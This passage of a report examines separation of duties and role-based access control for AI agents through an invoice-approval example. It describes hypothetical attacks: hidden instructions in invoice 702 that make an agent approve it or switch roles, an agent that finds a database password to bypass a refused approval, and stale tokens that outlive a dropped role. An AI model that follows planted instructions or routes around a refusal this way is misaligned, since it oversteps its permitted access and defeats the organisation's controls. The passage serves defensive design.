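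Only the actor fields reveal that `shared_agent` is serving both Ana and Ben. A system could use them to count roles by agent. Let `acted_by(a)` be all the open sessions in which agent `a` appears as an actor:

`for every (rs, n) in DSD and every agent a: |(⋃ session_roles(s), over all s in acted_by(a)) ∩ rs| < n`

This is another extension to the standard. It would refuse the Approver session for Ben while Ana's Requester session was open. It would also stop the agent from submitting one invoice for Ana while approving a different one for Ben, and it would constantly block an agent that served a large office in this way. The agent could still approve invoice 640 after Ana's session closed.

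The department would do better to store the actor with the invoice. When `shared_agent` submits invoice 640 for Ana, the accounting system records both names. It later refuses a request to approve the invoice if either the person or the agent making the request took part in the submission. This record is the history that Chadwick and colleagues proposed, with the agent's identity added. To cover subagents, it should include every agent in the chain, because the current actor might be a new subagent each time.

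Whichever rule the department chooses, some component has to keep a record of earlier requests. A token doesn't list other open sessions, and the accounting system normally receives one token at a time. Under the main draft, each trust domain has exactly one logical token server, which makes that server a convenient place to count roles. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let companies set their own policies for issuing tokens, so the server could refuse a token that would create a conflict. They don't define such a policy, so the department would have to write one and store the records it needs.

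The records also depend on the agent identifying itself. If it logs in with Ana's password, the token server records only Ana. An access token obtained on her behalf may lack an `act` field, because Raut's draft does not require one. The department would have to reject agent requests whose tokens lack the field, or identify the agent by its registered client ID instead.

Suppose Ana submits an invoice in the department's own system, but Ben approves it on another firm's platform, where the original transaction token is not valid. *Txn-Token Chaining Profile* (Fletcher, 2026) addresses how to carry a transaction's authorisation details to a partner without exposing internal credentials. Even with those details, the partner could tell that `shared_agent` had carried out both steps only if it also knew which agent had submitted the invoice.

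## Does the check at activation bind what the agent does afterwards?

Suppose `purchasing_agent` is working as a Requester when it opens invoice 702, which contains a hidden instruction to approve the invoice at once. The model may follow the instruction and call the approval tool. If every tool call passes through `CheckAccess`, the call fails because only the Approver role carries that permission, and that role is not active. Neither the model's reasoning nor the wording of the instruction changes this result. Muruaga similarly argues that a planted instruction is dangerous only if the agent has the authority to carry it out, so a company can limit the damage even if the model remains open to manipulation.

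`CheckAccess` controls which operations the agent may perform, but not how well it performs them. It receives no amount, bank account or reason, so an agent with the Payer role active can still pay a forged invoice. Muruaga's gateway also does not check whether a permitted action is the right one.

Even the control over operations does not account for what the agent did under an earlier role. It can also fail because of how the company issues tokens, where it keeps its keys or who activates the roles.

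### One invoice, two roles

`purchasing_agent` holds the Requester and Approver roles but may activate only one at a time. It submits invoice 702 as a Requester, drops that role, activates Approver and approves the invoice, just as Ana approved her own laptops.

The remedy is again a complete record of who handled each invoice. If the system accepted the submission while its log was offline, invoice 702 would later appear to have no submitter, and the agent could approve it. Muruaga's gateway avoids this by refusing any action for which it cannot produce evidence.

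The record should also identify the exact version of the invoice. *L3M* (2026), a paper on a runtime for agents that extend their own abilities, describes a pattern in which one party writes a program, a gate approves it and another party runs it. The approval identifies the program's exact bytes, so it does not cover later changes. The accounting system could similarly store a digital fingerprint of invoice 702 with the approval. If anyone then altered the supplier's bank account on the invoice, the fingerprint would no longer match and the system could block the payment.

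General audit logs are a poor substitute for this record. According to Microsoft, Entra's audit logs do not distinguish agent identities from other identities by default. The logs record an agent identity's operations under a service principal and those of an agent's user account under a user. An agent with both could submit invoice 702 under one and approve it under the other, and the log would show two different names. To find out that the same agent did both, the department would have to trace each name back to the agent.

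### A token that outlives its role

Many access tokens carry their own proof of validity. The accounting system checks the token's signature and expiry time, reads the role from it and accepts the call without contacting the server that issued it. `DropActiveRole` removes the role from the session but does not change the copy in the token. Suppose that Requesters may also correct invoices after submitting them:

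| Time | What the agent does | Active role set | Tokens that still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Gets a one-hour Requester token | `{Requester}` | Requester |
| 9:10 | Submits invoice 702 and drops Requester | `{}` | Requester |
| 9:11 | Activates Approver and gets a token for it | `{Approver}` | Requester, Approver |
| 9:12 | Approves invoice 702 | `{Approver}` | Requester, Approver |
| 9:20 | Raises the amount on invoice 702 with the old token | `{Approver}` | Requester, Approver |

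The active role set never breaks the dynamic rule, but from 9:11 to 10:00 the agent can use both roles. The problem also affects people. Microsoft warns of a similar one in Privileged Identity Management (PIM), its service for temporary access to powerful roles. PIM removes a role within seconds of deactivation, but an application that has cached the role may keep allowing access.

One remedy is for the token server to notify the accounting system of the change. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines messages for this purpose and covers "robotic users" as well as human ones. The OpenID Foundation approved the final specification in September 2025, according to SGNL (2025), Tulshibagwale's employer.

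Two of the specification's message types could help here. `session-revoked` ends a session, or every session that matches a description, such as a given user's sessions on a given device. `token-claims-change` reports a new value for a claim in a token. One of the specification's examples identifies a token by its ID and reports that its `role` value has changed to `ro-admin`.

The token server would have to send such a message each time the agent dropped a role. Developers would have to program this deliberately, because dropping a role is not a security incident and the standard's `DropActiveRole` notifies nobody. CAEP supplies only the message, so the accounting system would also have to keep a list of changed tokens and check each incoming token against it.

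Support for role changes may also vary between products. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) describes use cases for revoked sessions, changed credentials and changes in a device's compliance with company policy. It does not list `token-claims-change`, and a product does not have to support every listed case. A buyer should therefore ask whether a product supports role changes. If it supports only `session-revoked`, the department can end the agent's session at each change of role and open a new one.

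The messages travel asynchronously, so the old token works until the accounting system has processed them. A person might not notice a gap of two seconds, but an agent can make a tool call in that time. To close the gap, the token server could treat Requester as active until its token expires, as in the three-day job, or until the accounting system confirms that it no longer accepts the token. With five-minute tokens, the agent would wait at most five minutes at each switch.

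The accounting system could instead have a central server decide whether to allow each call. In Muruaga's tests, 99 per cent of authorization decisions took no more than 0.24 milliseconds on an idle machine, although a request over a busy network would take longer.

CAEP could also help with the user-based dynamic rule, which needs a list of all of a user's open sessions. A receiver can build this list from CAEP's `session-established` and `session-presented` messages, but neither has a standard field for active roles, so the department would have to get those separately.

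### Calls that never reach the check

Suppose the approval tool refuses `purchasing_agent`, which has only Requester active. The agent also has a shell, which lets it run commands on its computer. It finds the accounting database's password in a settings file and runs a command that marks invoice 702 as approved. The database accepts the password, and `CheckAccess` never runs. An agent could do this without malice if it took the refusal for a technical fault and looked for another way to finish the job.

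Preventing this requires complete mediation, meaning that every route to a protected object goes through the check. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) describes how many companies work against this by setting up an agent like an employee's computer, with a fixed set of credentials for everything its role might need. All those credentials are exposed during every task, even tasks that use none of them.

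Noyan's remedy is to keep unneeded credentials away from the agent so it cannot misuse them. The department could store the database password in a gateway that uses it only after `CheckAccess` returns true. The agent's shell should also have no network route to the database, in case the agent finds the password elsewhere. *L3M* illustrates this kind of isolation with software builds. One agent fetches public packages, while the steps that build and run the program have no network access.

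Officially granted permissions can also bypass a role check. Microsoft says an Entra administrator can give an agent access through roles, OAuth permission grants, access packages, group memberships and other routes. If an OAuth grant lets the agent approve invoices, deactivating its Approver role may not stop it from doing so. Microsoft prevents even administrators from granting agents some of the most dangerous permissions. One is `RoleManagement.ReadWrite.All`, which includes full control over roles and would presumably let an agent assign roles to itself.

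The department can test for such routes by deactivating all the agent's roles and telling it to approve a dummy invoice by any means. If the agent succeeds, some route avoids the check. A route may still exist if the agent fails, because a better agent, or the same one on another attempt, might find it.

### Who activates the role

The hidden text in invoice 702 could also include an instruction to drop Requester and activate Approver first. `AddActiveRole` would accept the call, because activating a role doesn't require anyone else's approval. An attacker who controls the agent can therefore use every role the agent can activate for itself, one after another.

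A company can close this route by having someone else activate the role. PIM offers this for human users. An administrator makes Ben eligible for a role, meaning he must activate it before he can use it. Ben requests activation, passes an identity check and gives a reason. If the administrator has required approval for that role, the request goes to one or more approvers.

Microsoft sets these rules for approval:

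- Approvers have 24 hours to respond, after which Ben must submit a new request.
- The first approver to respond decides the outcome.
- Approvers cannot approve their own requests.
- Service principals cannot approve requests at all.

Without the approval requirement, Ben can activate the role himself. Microsoft's sample request for this contains the action `selfActivate` and a one-sentence justification. A language model could easily write that sentence, so requiring a justification would not stop a misled agent.

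PIM's activation also differs from the standard's because it temporarily assigns the role to the user, whereas `AddActiveRole` affects only one session. It is therefore more like a time-limited `AssignUser`, and the role could be available in all of Ben's sessions.

Agents generally cannot use the activation procedure for Azure roles. According to Microsoft's *Eligible and time-bound role assignments in Azure RBAC*, applications, service principals and managed identities cannot have eligible assignments because they cannot perform the activation steps. An agent that runs as a service principal must have an active assignment, which gives it the role without an activation step, though the assignment may have an end date.

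Microsoft offers agents access packages instead. According to Microsoft, an agent receives access for a fixed period after an approver accepts the request. The agent's sponsor is notified before the access expires and can request an extension if company policy permits, though the extension may require another approval. Someone other than the agent therefore decides whether to grant access, although the agent can request the package itself.

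Neither PIM nor an access package ties the approval to an invoice. The approver agrees that someone may have a role for a set period, which is five hours in Microsoft's sample request. If `purchasing_agent` had the Approver role for that long, it could approve invoice 702 and any other invoice that arrived during those five hours. It could then act on the hidden text without another activation. A user also cannot end the access immediately, because PIM does not let users deactivate a role within five minutes of activating it. The department would still need the invoice record to stop the agent from approving its own submissions.

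Having another agent activate the role would be a weak safeguard. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that splitting an action and its review between two AI agents provides less security than splitting them between two people. It also warns that managing agents' permissions under existing systems could take people a lot of time. PIM avoids the weaker form of review by barring service principals as approvers, but an agent may also have a user account, so a company should check whether that account could approve requests. Microsoft has no general ban on agents as approvers, and the Entra roles it lets them hold include Customer LockBox Access Approver.

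An ordinary program could activate the role without taking up anyone's time. The department's workflow software could open an Approver session for an agent only when an invoice is waiting for approval and the record shows that the agent did not submit it. Hidden text in the invoice could not change either fact. *L3M* has a built-in rule with a similar aim, which lets an agent issue grants to its children but never to itself. That rule would not be enough here, because a misled parent could start a subagent and grant it the power to approve.

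### Asking the model to respect its roles

Muruaga argues that a model can ignore an instruction in its prompt such as "You are a Requester. Never approve an invoice," and that an attacker can override it. An approval step written into a prompt is therefore not equivalent to one that a separate gateway enforces. *Bounded Agents* treats everything the model writes as data that cannot authorize an action. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* describes a tool, Progent, that also works outside the model's judgement, applying fixed rules to each tool call.

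*LLMAC* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position and proposes using a language model to decide access. The model would combine role-based rules with rules about attributes and ownership, and explain each decision in plain language. This could help with policies that administrators find hard to write as fixed rules. But if the model reads invoice 702 to judge the request, it is exposed to the hidden text too.

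OrgAccess, a 2025 benchmark by Sanyal and colleagues, tests how well models follow access rules in invented organisations with hierarchies and permissions. Even GPT-4.1 struggled when several rules interacted, according to *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025). GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, so that result is weak evidence about current models.

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* adds role permissions for particular tables and columns to Spider and BIRD, two collections of questions that models answer by writing database queries, to make the test more realistic. A model may therefore have to recognise that a role can read one column of a table but not another. The paper also includes prompts from OrgAccess, which cover organisational rules.

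*Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) examines whether training helps by comparing two kinds of classifier with a model trained to adapt its answer to the user's role. It tests them against jailbreaks, mismatched roles and planted instructions.

Noyan's 2026 evaluation tests a related skill, working out which permissions a task needs. The dataset has 600 task descriptions from a fictional company with six departments, and 15 possible permissions. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a relatively small language model, on 500 descriptions and tested it on the other 100. Instead of training Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from 2025, Noyan gave it six worked examples.

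| Result on 100 tasks | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that received at least one unneeded permission | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks that lost at least one needed permission | 21% | 11% |
| Precision, averaged over permissions | 0.897 | 0.842 |
| F1 score, which combines precision and recall | 0.881 | 0.886 |

The two models were about equally accurate overall, but RoBERTa-large withheld too much and Haiku granted too much. With only 100 test tasks, the 21 per cent figure could easily be off by 8 points in either direction. Haiku was the smallest model in its family, so a larger one might do better.

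A high benchmark score would not make a model equivalent to `CheckAccess`, because a benchmark measures average behaviour on prompts that researchers chose, while an attacker can look for the prompts that fail. If a model refused 99 per cent of forbidden requests and each attempt were independent, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

Training a model to respect roles is still useful where an outside check has nothing to block. If the agent reads a confidential price list for Chloe and then answers a question from Ana, `CheckAccess` cannot stop it from mentioning a price. The price list is already in the model's context, and writing a reply may not count as an operation on a protected object.

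### Roles or permissions for each task

Some researchers doubt that a business role is the right unit of permission for an agent. Noyan argues that roles were a compromise for human workers, because nobody could work out separate permissions for everything an employee did in a day. An agent's tasks arrive as text, which a program can read before deciding what to allow.

Two more papers argue for narrower permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that role membership is too coarse for decisions about individual tool calls. It gives the example of a "support assistant" role, whose permissions should vary with the customer, the ticket's state and the data's sensitivity. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that fixed credentials are inadequate in high-stakes fields such as healthcare. It recommends granting access only for the duration of the task,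 with human approval where appropriate.

The main argument for keeping roles is clarity. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) treats a role as a set of permissions that a company has approved in advance. The current task then narrows which tools the agent can use within that set. Roles let operators see the most an agent could do, reuse a role for several agents, and log each action under the role that permitted it.

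*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) responds to the objection that roles are too coarse by making them smaller. It starts from a formal description of the work and gives each role a list of processes and access to only the data those processes need. If a role can reach anything else, the designer divides the work again. Smaller roles limit the harm from one faulty step by the model, although the paper acknowledges that a single agent could logically perform all the roles.

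Using smaller roles means having more of them, a problem *LLMAC* calls "role explosion". If the purchasing department created a role for every kind of invoice, its administrator would have to remember to add many more roles to the separation rules.

Microsoft Entra does not let agents hold the most powerful roles, such as Global Administrator. Microsoft describes the permitted roles as lower privileged, but they include Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator. A company that relied on this outer limit alone would still allow its agents broad powers.

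Noyan tried to measure how much further an agent's permissions are reduced when they depend on its task as well as its role. In this design, an agent gets a permission only if the department's role allows it, the classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no rule forbids the combination. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk and used granting every permission as the baseline. Roles alone cut the weighted total by 27.9 per cent, and adding the classifier increased the cut to 84.4 per cent.

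The difference is large, but the measure also counts permissions that the system removed by mistake. Before the experiments, Noyan decided that for practical use, fewer than 10 per cent of tasks should lose a needed permission and precision should be at least 0.90. None of the six settings tried with each model met both conditions. Noyan replies that a missing permission delays work but does not help an attacker, whereas an extra one can be dangerous. A company could also set the classifier to log problems without blocking tasks, but an agent would then keep the permissions it did not need.

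Defenders of roles can also point out that attackers can manipulate task descriptions. Noyan's earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), concedes that an altered description can make the classifier grant too much, and that the classifier is not a sufficient defence by itself. It argues that the attacker can still obtain at most what the role allows, minus any forbidden combinations, but this limit depends on keeping roles.

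The two sides are therefore closer than they appear. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends using roles for broad entitlements and other methods for the details of each call. Muruaga's system also combines a role's permissions with a task declared at the start of the session, which can only narrow those permissions. In Muruaga's tests, checking actions against the declared task reduced successful destruction from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent and successful manipulation from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent.

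Granting only the permissions each task needs does not alone separate duties. If the task is "handle invoice 702 from submission to approval", a perfect classifier would grant permission both to submit and to approve the invoice, because the task needs both. Noyan's forbidden combinations are meant to catch such cases, but they added no measurable benefit while the classifier was working. When Noyan bypassed the classifier, the forbidden combinations removed 11.5 to 13.6 per cent of the weighted permissions in three departments and blocked 6 to 31 per cent of their legitimate tasks.

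The experiment checked each task's whole list of permissions before work began. At that point, a task that needs two permissions for unrelated purposes looks the same as one that would combine them harmfully. Noyan concludes that separation-of-duty rules have to apply while the agent works and use finer-grained permissions. In the purchasing department, this means checking the record of who submitted invoice 702 when the agent tries to approve it.
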